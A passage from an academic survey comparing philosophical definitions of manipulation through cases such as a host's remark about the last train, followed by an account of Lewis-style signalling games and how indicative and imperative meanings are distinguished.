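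Noggle faced a version of this problem in 1996. Reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance, and nobody has a procedure for deciding which facts are relevant to a choice. Noggle's definition appeals to what the influencer considers ideal for the target, rather than to objective ideals or to what the target considers ideal.

His first reason is a parallel with lying. A person who asserts something he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true, so a person who tries to lead others astray should count as manipulative even if he is mistaken about what would lead them astray. His second reason is that people should be able to tell whether they are acting manipulatively, because otherwise a rule against it would make little sense. Suppose Helen sincerely tells Paul about his sister's lease, and the lease turns out to be irrelevant. Under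 an objective standard, she might have manipulated him without any way of knowing it.

Noggle's choice has the uncomfortable result that a racist who stirs up racial fears he considers justified is not acting manipulatively, and neither is a child who sulks because he honestly believes his wishes matter more than other people's. Noggle accepts both conclusions, but says that the racist deserves criticism for being a racist and may even be worse than a cynic who only pretends to share those fears. Hanna prefers an objective standard, and Anne Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent on the question.

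Werner develops the objection by changing the racist example. A school principal speaks with elaborate condescension to a student from an oppressed group. He wants her to fear his own group, and he thinks this fear is ideal for her because it reminds her of her place. He may want to stop her from thinking clearly too, which by his standards would also improve her, since he thinks someone like her should obey without thinking.

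Werner then imagines Egon, who values nothing except satisfying his own desires. Egon is convinced that other people's beliefs and emotions are ideal when they serve his interests. He lies, frightens and flatters, but he never tries to move anyone away from what he considers ideal for them, so Noggle's definition seems to imply that he never manipulates anyone.

Noggle might say that truth is the ideal for beliefs whatever Egon thinks, and that the influencer decides only how to apply such ideals. Egon's lies would then be manipulative, but he could still play on people's fears and vanity without counting as a manipulator. The principal could avoid counting as one for the same reason. Baron, Kate Manne and Klenk avoid the problem by not requiring a manipulator to intend to lead anyone astray.

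One could also require the influencer to take up the target's standpoint. Egon's views would then count as views about what is ideal for other people only if he had formed them by trying to see things from their side, which he has never done. Werner finds it unclear whether Noggle's account includes such a requirement. He argues that any version of it that is both plausible and definite would make the account depend on whether the influencer's beliefs are valid.

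The principal might sincerely imagine himself in the student's position and conclude that he would want to know his place. Anyone who replies that he has imagined it badly is judging his beliefs by a standard other than his own. A stricter definition might require influencers to adopt the target's own view of what is relevant, but that would affect cases in which the target is mistaken. When Anna keeps facts about fetal development from Bob, she is saving him from a mistake by her standards but withholding something he needs by his. Breakey calls this manipulation, while Noggle's definition implies that it isn't.

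Judging influence by the influencer's own standards seems right for honest mistakes, since it would be strange to accuse Helen of manipulation because she was wrong about a lease. But it seems wrong for Egon, whose beliefs about what is good for other people take no account of those people. A definition could treat the two cases differently, but anyone applying it would then have to judge some of the influencer's values, which Noggle had hoped to avoid.

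The definition is also hard to apply in practice. To find out whether Smith is manipulating Jones by making him angry, an observer must know how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be and already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. Noggle concludes that people should mostly examine their own intentions and feel guilty where appropriate, and that blaming others for manipulation will seldom be fair. Werner doubts that the definition gives much guidance even to people who examine themselves. They can compare what they are doing with their own ideals for the other person, but the definition gives them no reason to ask whether those ideals are any good.

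### Intending to apply pressure

Noggle explained Hansel's sulking as an attempt to distort Gretel's sympathy. A simpler description is that Hansel was putting pressure on her. Under Michael Kligman and Charles Culver's 1992 definition, an attempt to influence someone becomes manipulative when the influencer mainly aims to get the person's assent by "bringing pressure to bear, in a deliberate and calculated way", rather than to convince them in good faith that an action fits their own assessment of the outcome.

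This definition fits nagging well, and also the physician who makes it clear that a refusal will be upsetting. But Kligman and Culver say that the pressure acts on what the influencer takes to be the "manipulable features" of a person's motivation, so their definition relies on a prior idea of what manipulation is. Without that qualification, it would cover a union that announces a strike to put deliberate pressure on an employer, which people don't ordinarily call manipulation.

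Defining manipulation as pressure would also miss Iago, who gets his way without putting any pressure on Othello. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, most philosophers who describe manipulation as pressure mean only that some manipulation takes this form. In 1978, Joel Rudinow combined the two forms by defining manipulation as influence through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Patricia Greenspan suggested in 2003 that manipulation involves elements of both coercion and deception, but some peer pressure involves no deception and some misdirection involves no pressure. Rudinow's definition avoids this problem because it requires only one of the two forms, but it doesn't explain why people use one word for such different things.

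In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle tries to find what trickery and pressure have in common. His Mistake Account defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or unwarranted guilt. Pressure produces a different mistake, which philosophers call akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment. For example, a mother believes her son is too young for a phone but buys him one to stop his weeks of nagging. She makes a mistake by doing what she thinks she shouldn't, even though she has no false beliefs about phones.

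The account depends on whether manipulative pressure works through akrasia, and the encyclopedia cites Cohen's criticism of this claim. A case Cohen takes from Barnhill shows why somebody might doubt it. A couple have agreed to decide between themselves where the family will go on holiday. One wants to go camping and the other doesn't. During the discussion, the first calls out to the children, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and the second parent correctly judges that it is now better to go than to disappoint them. The second parent is acting on their best judgment and has no false belief about what the children want, so it is hard to find the mistake.

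Noggle could say that the first parent has changed the situation, not the other parent's mind. In 1996 he was reluctant to call such cases manipulation. He suggested the word "maneuvering", and compared the difference to that between herding cattle and riding a horse. This would save the definition, but the definition would then have to exclude other kinds of pressure too. When Irving threatens to withdraw his friendship, he gives Tonya a real reason to do what he wants, and she may weigh it sensibly. If her decision involves no mistake, then emotional blackmail, one of the standard examples of manipulation, isn't always manipulation.

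The two philosophers have since addressed their disagreement directly in an exchange that De Marco and Davies arranged for an issue of the *Journal of Practical Ethics* scheduled for September 2026. De Marco and Davies also plan to publish commentaries by four other authors in March 2027.

### Intention as one feature among several

In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) suspects that attempts to define manipulation keep failing because it has no definition. Cohen counts a wide variety of cases as manipulation and illustrates them with an ordinary morning. A man sets his alarm clock ten minutes fast to hurry himself out of bed. His toothpaste contains a white pigment whose only purpose is to suggest cleanliness. He tells his small daughter that dressing faster than he does will show that she is truly grown up, and he sends a colleague a slightly dramatised explanation of why he is late.

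He thinks the most popular definition, that manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's reason, captures a surprising number of tactics. But smiling at a clerk to get better service also bypasses the clerk's reason, and people don't normally call that manipulative.

In the chapter *Manipulation*, Cohen (2025) treats manipulation as a cluster concept, which has a set of criteria, none of them necessary. The more criteria a case meets, the closer it is to the prototype. Two of Cohen's ten criteria are the kind and intensity of the influencer's intention. Others include getting into the target's head, exploiting a psychological vulnerability, lack of transparency, acting for the influencer's own sake, and making the target a pawn in a larger plan. Another is whether people would expect that sort of influence in the circumstances.

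In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, Cohen unites the list with the metaphor of "mechanification", or treating people as if they were machines, which he describes as the essence of manipulation. Noggle's levers are a similar image, but Noggle uses them to explain a definition. Cohen thinks that people perceive whether an influence is manipulative by taking in many features at once, much as they recognise a family resemblance.

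This view explains why the other accounts each seem right about some cases. Nagging exploits a weakness even though it is transparent, while Bronson's answer is far from transparent but exploits no particular weakness. The view also implies that an influence with enough of the other features could be manipulative without a manipulative intention. But the list gives little help with disputed cases. Two people could agree about all ten features of version (c) and still disagree about whether the host was manipulating the guest, because Cohen offers no formula for weighing the features against each other.

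Cohen also counts so many harmless influences as manipulation that he denies manipulation is even typically bad. This would surprise people who use the word as a criticism, but it makes sense if telling a child that she is grown up belongs in the same category as what Iago does to Othello.

### The four train remarks

None of these accounts implies that the host manipulates the guest in version (a), where the host just answers a question. The table shows what they imply about the other three versions, assuming that the host in version (d) lies to make the guest leave early.

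| Account | (b) Open hint | (c) True remark, hidden purpose | (d) Lie about the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Ambrosio | No | Yes, if missing the visitor sets back the guest's goals | Yes, unless the lie serves the guest's goals |
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | No | Unclear, since only the purpose is hidden | Yes |
| Bělohrad | No | Yes, if the host feigns another purpose | Yes |
| Whitfield | No, unless deniability is enough | Yes | Yes |
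| Mills | No | No, since the train is a good reason to leave | Yes |
| Noggle, 1996 | No | Yes, if the host thinks the visitor is relevant to the guest's decision | Yes |
| Gorin | No | Yes, if the host would have said anything that worked | Yes |
| Hanna | No | Probably not, since a relevant fact is a rational means | Yes, if a lie is a nonrational means |
| Renzo | No | Yes, if the host means to keep the guest from acting on a reason to stay | Yes |
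| Kligman and Culver | Only if the host relies on the guest's embarrassment | No | No |
| Noggle, 2025 | Only if the guest leaves against his or her better judgment | Yes, if leaving is a mistake that the host induced | Yes |
| Cohen | Slight resemblance to the prototype | Strong resemblance | Depends on its other features |

Most of the disagreement is about version (c), and much of it depends on who the visitor is. If the visitor is an old friend whom the guest has been hoping to see, the host is withholding something the host knows the guest would want to consider, so Noggle's 1996 definition applies. If the visitor is the host's accountant, who has come to discuss the host's taxes, the host may sincerely think the visit has nothing to do with the guest. Noggle's definition then doesn't apply, but Whitfield's does, because the host is steering the guest out of the house and hiding why.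 Whitfield's verdict seems harsh here, since hosts often want their guests to leave for private reasons, and a true remark about the train is a fairly considerate way to get them to go.

The accounts disagree even about the lie in version (d). Cohen argues that deception and manipulation only partly overlap, so a lie isn't automatically manipulative, whereas Noggle's 1996 account implies that it is. The accounts would also disagree if the host lied to get the guest away from a violent visitor. For Noggle, the lie would still be manipulative, because the host is trying to give the guest a belief that the host thinks is false. D'Ambrosio's definition may not apply, since the guest presumably wants to avoid being attacked. Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's definition but adds that the influence makes people fall short of these ideals in ways that are typically, or in the circumstances probably,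 not in their self-interest. Whether the protective lie is manipulative on her view depends on whether one considers lies of that kind in general or the effect of this one on the guest.

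## Manipulation through recklessness, self-deception or indifference

Most of the accounts compared above apply to a host who has a plan for the guest. The host in version (e) of the train remark has no plan, but speaks out of habit and has never noticed what the habit is for. Marcia Baron, Kate Manne and Michael Klenk have all argued that people can manipulate others without planning to lead them astray, and sometimes without realising what they are doing.

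### Getting one's way without caring how

In a 2014 chapter, Baron argues that a manipulator need not intend to mislead. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her view, it is enough to aim to get others to do what one wants while being reckless about how one does it. Suppose Irving wants Tonya to come on a trip and tells her that her friends will think less of her if she stays at home. He hasn't asked them, and he hasn't considered whether it is true. Noggle's 1996 definition may not apply, because Irving isn't trying to give Tonya a belief that he considers false. On Baron's view he is still manipulating her, because he wants her to come and says whatever seems likely to work.

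Baron adds that manipulators need not be aware of this intention. Irving might sincerely think that he is just keeping Tonya informed. This stretches the word "reckless", since criminal lawyers usually reserve it for people who know about a risk and take it anyway. They call people negligent for missing a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, and that may describe Irving better.

Baron's formula also doesn't specify what the manipulator has to be reckless about. A man who waves a loaded gun to make his neighbours turn their music down is reckless about how he gets his way, but he is threatening them rather than manipulating them. The encyclopedia raises a similar problem for Baron's 2003 account, which treats manipulativeness as the vice of going too far in influencing others, whether in the means, the amount or the ends. (The opposite vice is doing too little, such as letting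 a drunk guest drive home.) Someone who keeps offering sound arguments after being asked to stop is trying too hard to influence the other person, but doesn't seem to be manipulating them. The 2014 formula works better if the recklessness concerns the other person's thinking, for instance whether Tonya will end up with a false belief or an exaggerated fear.

### Joan's gifts

Irving knows that he wants Tonya to come, but Joan, the woman in Manne's example (also from 2014), seems not to know what she is after. She thinks that some of her relatives pay her too little attention, and she gives them extravagant gifts. According to the encyclopedia, Manne tells the story so that the gifts look like a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this.

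If Joan were just being generous, she would presumably spend as much on a niece who visits every Sunday as on a nephew who never calls. If she sends the nephew the most expensive gifts, and spends more the longer he stays away, it is reasonable to suspect another motive. She might also be hurt if he thanked her cheerfully and still didn't call. Her family could notice all this long before she did.

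In an earlier workshop paper, *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* (2012), Manne assumes that manipulative behaviour has to be intentional, but denies that intentional behaviour has to be entirely deliberate or transparent to the person. Joan could therefore intend her nephew to feel guilty without admitting it to herself. Alonso's claim that people can form intentions through unconscious processes would also allow this. In the 2014 chapter, Manne goes further and suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. For example, Joan might resolve not to make her nephew feel bad, yet enclose a card telling him that he needn't trouble to write back.

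Someone who thinks manipulation requires a more conscious intention can reply that Joan isn't manipulating anybody. Perhaps she is lonely and gives most to the nephew because she misses him most, in which case his guilt would be a side effect of her affection.

That is a good reason for caution about real people, but it doesn't defeat the example, because Manne can stipulate that Joan's motive is to make the nephew feel guilty. Manne's critic would then have to say that this motive isn't enough for manipulation. Suppose a cousin sends the nephew identical parcels for the same reason, but is fully aware of it. It would be strange to say that only the cousin is guilt-tripping him. It is more natural to say that they both are, and that the cousin is more cynical about it. Joan therefore does seem to be manipulating the nephew, but her case shows only that manipulators can hide an intention from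 themselves. It doesn't show that someone can manipulate without having one.

Noggle's 1996 definition might not cover Joan even if she understood herself completely. She thinks her relatives neglect her, so she may well think they ought to feel guilty. If so, she would be trying to make them feel an emotion she considers appropriate, which Noggle doesn't count as manipulation.

### Children and people with manipulative habits

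Young children sometimes behave in ways that adults call manipulative. Suppose a three-year-old has learned that tears will get her a biscuit. Noggle's Hansel, who sulks over dinner, wants his disappointment to count for more than it should. The three-year-old has no idea how much her disappointment should count, so she can't be trying to exceed that amount. She has the aim that Baron requires, since she wants the biscuit, but "reckless" is an odd word for someone who hasn't yet learned what being careful means. The encyclopedia suggests that children often resort to such tactics because they have no other way, or none as effective, to get what they want.

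Some adults manipulate people out of habit. Psychologists associate manipulativeness with borderline and antisocial personality disorders, and Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, wrote in 2003 that for some patients it is "an integral part of their interpersonal style". According to the encyclopedia, being a child or having a personality disorder may reduce a person's blame, but it is counterintuitive for a theory to imply that such people cannot manipulate.

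That seems right, but observers can attribute manipulation to someone's personality too quickly. Bowers points out that manipulation may be a normal response to imprisonment and a low-key way of resisting. A prisoner who plays one guard off against another may have a clear plan.

Habit does not remove every intention from behaviour. A salesman who flatters all his customers without thinking still means to pay each compliment, but he may no longer have in mind the sale it is supposed to produce.

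### Klenk's indifference view

Klenk avoids asking how much such people have in mind by defining manipulation in terms of something that is missing. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk gives two conditions:

1. The influence is purposeful, meaning that it is directed at a particular goal.
2. The aim of revealing reasons to the target does not explain the choice of method.

The first condition excludes accidental effects. Klenk's *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2024) gives the example of a very tall person who may intimidate others without meaning to. The second condition distinguishes persuaders, who try to show people why they should do something, from manipulators, who use whatever will get them to do it.

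In *(Online) manipulation* (2021), Klenk called manipulation careless influence, and he has also called it negligent. He came to prefer "indifference" because "carelessness" suggested laziness, whereas manipulators often plan with great care. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), for example, he describes Iago as clever and highly deliberate, but utterly negligent about Othello's reasons, which matter to Iago only as a way to get Othello to behave as he wants. Klenk compares manipulation with what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech produced without concern for the truth. A liar, by contrast, sets out to communicate something false.

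According to Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, people can reveal reasons without arguing, through a picture, an insinuation or a display of emotion, provided that it helps the target recognise reasons and act on them. A photograph of a diseased lung could therefore count as revealing reasons if someone chose it to make the danger of smoking clear. The influencer also does not have to care how things turn out for the target. A marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a medicine need not care about the goals of everybody who reads it.

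This view covers most of the people a stricter definition misses. Klenk thinks some people sulk, charm and pressure others because they are consumed, consciously or not, by a need to get their own way. Joan fits this description if she chooses her gifts for the guilt they produce, and so does the three-year-old if she cries because crying gets her biscuits.

*Interpersonal Manipulation* also tries to make the second condition more exact with two tests. An influencer passes if

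- the influencer would have chosen another method had this one not revealed reasons to the target, and
- any method the influencer had chosen would have revealed reasons to the target.

Both tests misclassify honest mistakes. Helen told Paul about his sister's lease because she thought it gave him a reason to call. If the lease was irrelevant, her remark revealed no reason, and she made it anyway, so she fails both tests. Klenk's definition in terms of explanation does better, because Helen's aim of revealing a reason explains her remark even though she failed to reveal one.

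### Good arguments used because they work

Klenk's view implies, surprisingly, that someone can manipulate people by giving them good arguments. In one of his cases, a politician who doesn't care about the environment discovers that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election. Klenk considers this manipulation because she chose the arguments for their effectiveness. Her arguments do reveal reasons, so she passes one of his two tests. She fails the other because she wouldn't have chosen a different method if they hadn't. Klenk says in one place that failing either test makes someone a manipulator and in another that manipulators fail both, and his verdict on the politician holds only if failing one is enough.

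Klenk's defence of the verdict rests largely on intuition. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he imagines a political trickster who discovers that voters are rational and fully informed, and so switches to rational argument. Klenk has a "lingering sense" that the trickster would still be acting manipulatively.

One can share that sense and explain it differently. The trickster is a manipulative person and may be concealing his lack of conviction, but that doesn't make every argument he gives manipulative. A defence barrister may point out a real gap in the evidence only because it will help win the case, and she would happily have used a weaker argument if it had worked better. Few people would say that she manipulates the jury by doing this. Klenk's verdict is easier to accept in the case of James, who used sound arguments for atheism to bring about his cousin's death. But James has a terrible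 goal, and the indifference view is supposed to identify manipulation regardless of whether the goal is good or bad.

Klenk also imagines someone who can influence Mr Spock, the strictly logical character from *Star Trek*, only by sending him written proofs. Because proofs always reveal reasons to Spock, the test of whether the sender would otherwise have chosen another method seems to imply that nobody could manipulate him. Klenk thinks this is wrong and adds the other test to deal with it. This doesn't seem to help, since any proof the sender chose would pass that test too.

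Threats are also difficult for the view. Klenk distinguishes coercion from manipulation on the grounds that a coercer relies on the victim having a good reason to comply, which a credible threat provides. But one of his standard cases of manipulation is Mark, a horrible cook who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. Mark relies on Carola seeing a reason to eat, just as a robber relies on the victim seeing a reason to hand over a wallet. Both presumably chose a threat because they expected it to work.

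### Suits, comfort and shouting

A definition based on something missing may also cover too much, because people often influence one another without trying to reveal reasons. *Rethinking Manipulation* gives the example of someone who shouts "Hold the door!", but Klenk uses it only to illustrate his first condition, purposeful influence, and doesn't apply the second. The shout probably isn't manipulative on his view, since the hearer learns from it that somebody is coming and wants the door held, which is a reason to hold it. But a person running for a lift may not have thought about reasons at all. Klenk would then have to say that an unreflective wish to inform the hearer explains the shout.

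Dressing up for an interview is a harder case, because most candidates choose a suit only for the impression it makes. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk says that dressing up doesn't look like manipulation, but he doesn't explain why his definition wouldn't include it. He could say that a suit shows the interviewer that the candidate takes the job seriously. But this would clear only the candidates who chose the suit for that reason of manipulation, not those who would have worn anything interviewers preferred.

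Comforting people often has nothing to do with reasons either. Suppose a woman is miserable after a break-up and a friend tells her silly stories until she laughs. In *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, Manne says that cheering people up or soothing them need not be at all manipulative. She thinks that the person being comforted is open to being moved in this way, and that the friend pays attention to whether she still is. Manne contrasts this with the heroine of the film *Amélie*, who secretly tries to make other people happy. Amélie convinces a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to reconcile before he died. She also means well, but she doesn't know whether the widow would welcome this.

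On Klenk's definition, both the silly stories and Amélie's scheme seem to be manipulation, because neither the friend nor Amélie is trying to reveal reasons. Klenk might accept this. He says that lovers, parents and bantering friends can manipulate one another even when nobody expects them to give reasons, and that this can be legitimate. So he could say that the friend is manipulating her but doing nothing wrong. This is consistent, but it makes "manipulation" a much milder word than usual. It would also be awkward to say the same about the suit, since Klenk rejects a rival view partly because it counts the suit as manipulation.

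Klenk acknowledges that his definition could be too broad, but he raises the worry about generative AI systems, not about suits and silly stories.

### The host's habit

The host in version (e) means to mention the train but doesn't knowingly aim to get rid of anyone. Baron's and Manne's views apply only if the host has an aim that he or she hasn't noticed. Forgetting to mention the train on evenings when the company was especially good would suggest such an aim. If the host picked up the phrase from a parent and says it even to guests he or she begs to stay, there is probably no hidden aim, and the remark wouldn't be manipulative on either view.

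Klenk's view can apply even without a hidden aim. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk suggests replacing aims with functions. A website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, and he thinks this can be true even if nobody intended it. An influence is then purposeful if its function explains it, and manipulative if its method doesn't have the function of revealing reasons. Klenk adds that animals and simple artefacts can have goals in this sense. He is mainly interested in automated systems, but the same reading applies to a person's habits.

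On Millikan's account, the habit has the function of emptying the house if the host keeps it up because it has this effect. It isn't enough that the effect happens to suit the host. In version (e), the habit is for emptying the house, so the remark meets Klenk's first condition on the functional reading.

The second condition is harder to assess, because the habit works by giving guests a good reason to leave. One test is to imagine that the railway moves the last train to midnight. If the host starts saying "midnight", or stops mentioning the train, informing guests is part of why the habit persists, and the remark isn't manipulative. If the host keeps saying "ten" because it still gets guests to leave, the remark is manipulative on Klenk's view, even though the host doesn't realize anything is wrong.

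### Blame without a plan

Iago's blame is easy to explain because he set out to deceive Othello. Blame becomes harder to explain as the state of mind required for manipulation becomes weaker. Noggle wanted a rule against manipulation to be one that people can knowingly follow. Irving could follow it by asking Tonya's friends what they think before speaking for them. Joan would find it much harder because she sincerely believes she is being generous, and a three-year-old couldn't follow it at all.

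Klenk treats the wrongness of manipulation as a separate question, and thinks manipulation is wrong insofar as it violates norms that call for persuasion in a particular context. Parents may often manipulate small children without doing anything wrong, but they should increasingly give reasons as the children grow up. This view helps explain when manipulation is wrong, but not how much blame a manipulator deserves. A small child and a fraudster may both use whatever works without caring about anyone's reasons, but only the fraudster could be expected to know better.

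Manne's explanation is more useful here. In *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, she traces manipulative behaviour to a failure to take other people's wishes seriously, and says that the manipulator may be "morally unscrupulous or merely obtuse". Joan's nephew could then have a legitimate complaint even if Joan is only obtuse. He doesn't have to prove that she planned it, or think her wicked, to object that she keeps trying to make him feel guilty.

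What he says to her may also change how much she is to blame. Once he has told her how the parcels make him feel, she knows the risk of sending another, and she would be reckless in the legal sense if she did. Similarly, a guest might tell the host in version (e) that everybody always leaves straight after hearing about the train. If the host laughs and repeats the remark the following week, it will be much harder to explain it as habit.

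## Signals from senders that have no intentions

The host in version (e) of the train remark has never noticed what the habit is for, but a guest could point it out. A firefly can't be told what its flashes are for, and it presumably has no intentions about what other fireflies will believe or do. Biologists still call some of its flashes deceptive, and philosophers have asked whether such signals are more like reports or orders. Most of their answers use a model from the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*.

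### Lewis's signalling game

In a signalling game, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees or hears only the signal and then acts. The smallest interesting version has two states, two signals and two acts. Suppose one monkey can see whether a leopard or an eagle is coming, and another monkey can't. The second monkey should climb a tree to escape a leopard and hide in a bush to escape an eagle. The first can give a high call or a low call. Both monkeys get a payoff of 1 if the second does the right thing, and 0 if it doesn't.

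The sender has four possible rules. It can give the high call for leopards and the low call for eagles, do the reverse, always call high, or always call low. The receiver also has four. It can climb at the high call and hide at the low call, do the reverse, always climb, or always hide. Two of the sixteen combinations succeed every time, and Lewis called these signalling systems. In one, the sender calls high for leopards and low for eagles, and the receiver climbs at the high call and hides at the low call. In the other, both do the reverse. If leopards and eagles are equally common, a pair in which either monkey ignores what it sees or hears succeeds only half the time.

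Lewis assumed that both players choose their rules rationally. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) explains that Brian Skyrms later replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning. *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) describes one way the learning could work. The sender has an urn for each state, containing one ball for each signal, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, containing one ball for each act. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state, sends the signal it stands for, and puts it back. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal, performs the act it stands for, and puts it back. If the act is right for the state, each player adds another ball of the kind they drew to the same urn. Successful choices therefore become more likely, and the pair can end up with a signalling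 system even though neither player understands the game.

Larger games don't always lead to perfect communication. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez reports that just under 5% of random starting points never led to it in simulated evolution with three states, three signals and three acts.

In a signalling system, the monkeys' high call could mean "There's a leopard" or "Climb a tree!" Lewis allowed both readings. In *An adaptationist criterion for signal meaning*, Franke describes a signal's indicative meaning as the set of states in which senders use it, and its imperative meaning as the set of acts it triggers. Here each call goes with exactly one state and one act, so the monkeys' behaviour gives an observer no reason to prefer one reading. Millikan's example of a hen's food call, which both describes and directs, is similar.

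Lewis also showed that players who could reason about each other's choices would satisfy Grice's analysis of meaning. Franke points out that this applies only when we can sensibly attribute such reasoning to the sender, which we can't do for flowers or neurons.

### Who has to deliberate

Lewis suggested separating reports from orders by asking who has to deliberate. A signal is indicative if the receiver has to deliberate but the sender does not, and imperative if the sender has to deliberate and the receiver simply acts. Signals that fit both descriptions are neutral.

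Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, applies the idea to animals by treating deliberation as any mechanism that processes information and eventually produces an output such as a decision. Vervet monkeys that hear the call for a snake stand on two legs and look around, and they still have to decide what to do. When they hear the leopard call, they usually run straight up a tree. Huttegger suggests that the snake call is indicative and the leopard call imperative.

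The proposal also makes sense of some puzzling observations of California ground squirrels. They have one alarm call for predators in the air and another for predators on the ground, but they sometimes give the ground call for a hawk that is still far away and the aerial call for a ground predator that is already close. These would be mistakes if the calls named kinds of predator. Huttegger suggests reading the aerial call as an order to act at once and the ground call as a report that leaves time to decide.

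In Huttegger's version of the signalling game, each player chooses whether to deliberate as well as what to signal or do. In the first state, the players get a payoff only if the sender deliberates, the receiver doesn't, and the receiver chooses the first act. In the second state, they get a payoff only if the receiver deliberates, the sender doesn't, and the receiver chooses the second act. Each player has sixteen possible rules, and two combinations of the players' rules succeed every time. In both, the signal for the first state is imperative and the signal for the second is indicative.

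Zollman objected in 2011 that this doesn't capture how the two kinds of signal differ in the information they carry. A report should reveal the state without revealing what the receiver will do, and an order should do the reverse. But in Huttegger's successful combinations, anyone who knows the rules can infer both the state and the act from either signal.

According to Chen, Michael Franke objects that linguists studying an unfamiliar language don't identify its imperatives by finding out whether speakers deliberated before they spoke. In *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012), Franke argues that models should use the criteria by which linguists distinguish clause types across languages.

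Human examples support Franke. A messenger may pass on a general's order to retreat without thinking about it, and the receiving officer may spend an hour deciding whether to obey. Lewis's criterion would classify this message as a report, even though it is an order. Deliberation seems to be a better guide to why a report or an order is useful in a situation than to which one someone sent.

### Information about states and information about acts

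Zollman's game has one sender and two receivers, who need to do different things. Suppose a lookout can see whether a crowd is heading for the north or south gate of a stadium, and the crowd is equally likely to choose either. Ann should go to the gate where the crowd is, and Ben should guard the other one. The lookout can flash a red or a green light at each of them.

One solution is to flash the same colour at both guards, red if the crowd is heading north and green if it is heading south. When the light is red, Ann goes north and Ben goes south. The other is to flash red at whichever guard should go north and green at the one who should go south. Both guards follow the same rule, and neither needs to know where the crowd is.

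To measure the information a signal carries about something, Skyrms takes the base-2 logarithm of its probability given the signal and subtracts the logarithm of its probability without the signal. In the first solution, a red flash raises the probability that the crowd is heading north from 1/2 to 1:

log₂(1) − log₂(1/2) = 1 bit.

To calculate its information about the act, we consider an observer who sees a red flash but doesn't know which guard received it. Ann would go north and Ben would go south, so the probability that this guard will go north is still 1/2:

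log₂(1/2) − log₂(1/2) = 0 bits.

In the second solution, the figures are reversed. A guard who receives a red flash is certain to go north, so the flash carries 1 bit about the act. But it is equally likely that the flash went to Ann because the crowd is heading north or to Ben because the crowd is heading south, so it carries 0 bits about the crowd. Zollman classifies the flashes in the first solution as indicative and those in the second as imperative.

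This result seems right, but it depends on not knowing who received the flash. Ann knows that she received it, so if she also knows the lookout's rule, she can learn from a red flash, in either solution, both where the crowd is and where she should go. Zollman's measure identifies something that stays the same across receivers, which is a plausible feature of public language. "The crowd is heading north" describes the same fact to everybody, even if each person should respond differently. But we can't use the measure to determine whether a signal that only ever goes to one receiver is a report or an order.

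### Marking the difference

Chen notes that neither model has anything like the grammatical difference between "The door is closed" and "Close the door". Both sentences are about the same state of affairs, but their form shows which is the report and which is the order. Each signal in the earlier models is a single unit, so no part of it could mark it as a report or an order. Zollman's game also never produces reports and orders together, because all the signals in each solution are of one kind.

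Chen's game therefore uses signals with two parts. The state of the world has three components, A, B and C, each with two equally likely values. The sender sees A and B, while the receiver sees C and the signal. To illustrate the payoffs, suppose somebody has come to the receiver's house. The sender sees whether the visitor is a courier or a neighbour (A) and whether they are at the front or back door (B). The receiver knows whether he wants company (C). If the visitor is a courier, he must go to the door where they are waiting, whether or not he wants company. If the visitor is a neighbour, he should go to that door only if he wants company, and otherwise go to the other door.

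| Who has come (A) | Which door (B) | Receiver wants company (C) | Right act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | Front | Yes or no | Go to the front |
| Courier | Back | Yes or no | Go to the back |
| Neighbour | Front | Yes | Go to the front |
| Neighbour | Front | No | Go to the back |
| Neighbour | Back | Yes | Go to the back |
| Neighbour | Back | No | Go to the front |

Suppose the first part of the signal comes to indicate who is there and the second part which door they are at. When the first part indicates the courier, the receiver can choose the right door from the second part alone. When it indicates the neighbour, he must combine the second part with what he knows about his own wishes. Chen interprets the first part as a marker that makes the signal imperative for the courier and indicative for the neighbour. The second part is about the front or back door in both cases, just as the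 two sentences about the door share their content.

Simulated players who started with no shared code could learn such a system by the urn method, but they could also learn other perfect solutions. In eight of the game's perfect equilibria, each part of the signal tracks one component of the state, while in sixteen others the parts make sense only in combination. Players who reached one of these 24 equilibria reached one of the first eight about a third of the time.

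Chen shows that a marker can emerge without anybody intending to introduce one. Whether it marks orders is less clear, because it can also be read as a report that the courier has come. Treating it as a marker of orders also gives odd results for human speech. "The exit is on your left", shouted in a burning theatre, gives people all the information they need, so it would count as imperative. "Take whichever road is clear" would count as indicative, because the driver has to combine the instruction with what he can see. The marker separates signals by how much they leave the receiver to work out, which is close to Lewis's idea without the deliberation.

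The obligation that an order creates may be part of what is missing. One of the two models in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* defines directives by their practical effect on the conversation. Franke argues that this requires norms to evolve alongside meanings, which the standard signalling game doesn't allow for.

An experiment could show whether people treat arbitrary signals as reports or as orders. *Indicative versus Imperative Meaning in Cheap-Talk Games* (Sémirat, 2024) describes one conducted in February 2024 with 386 participants. Two of its treatments test whether a conflict of interest between the players affects which kind of meaning emerges. Two others impose a meaning on the players and then introduce a conflict, to see which kind lasts longer. When Sémirat presented the work that June, the analysis was still under way, and the first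 results suggested only that the two kinds of meaning are related to coordination and conflict.

### Information and influence in animal signals

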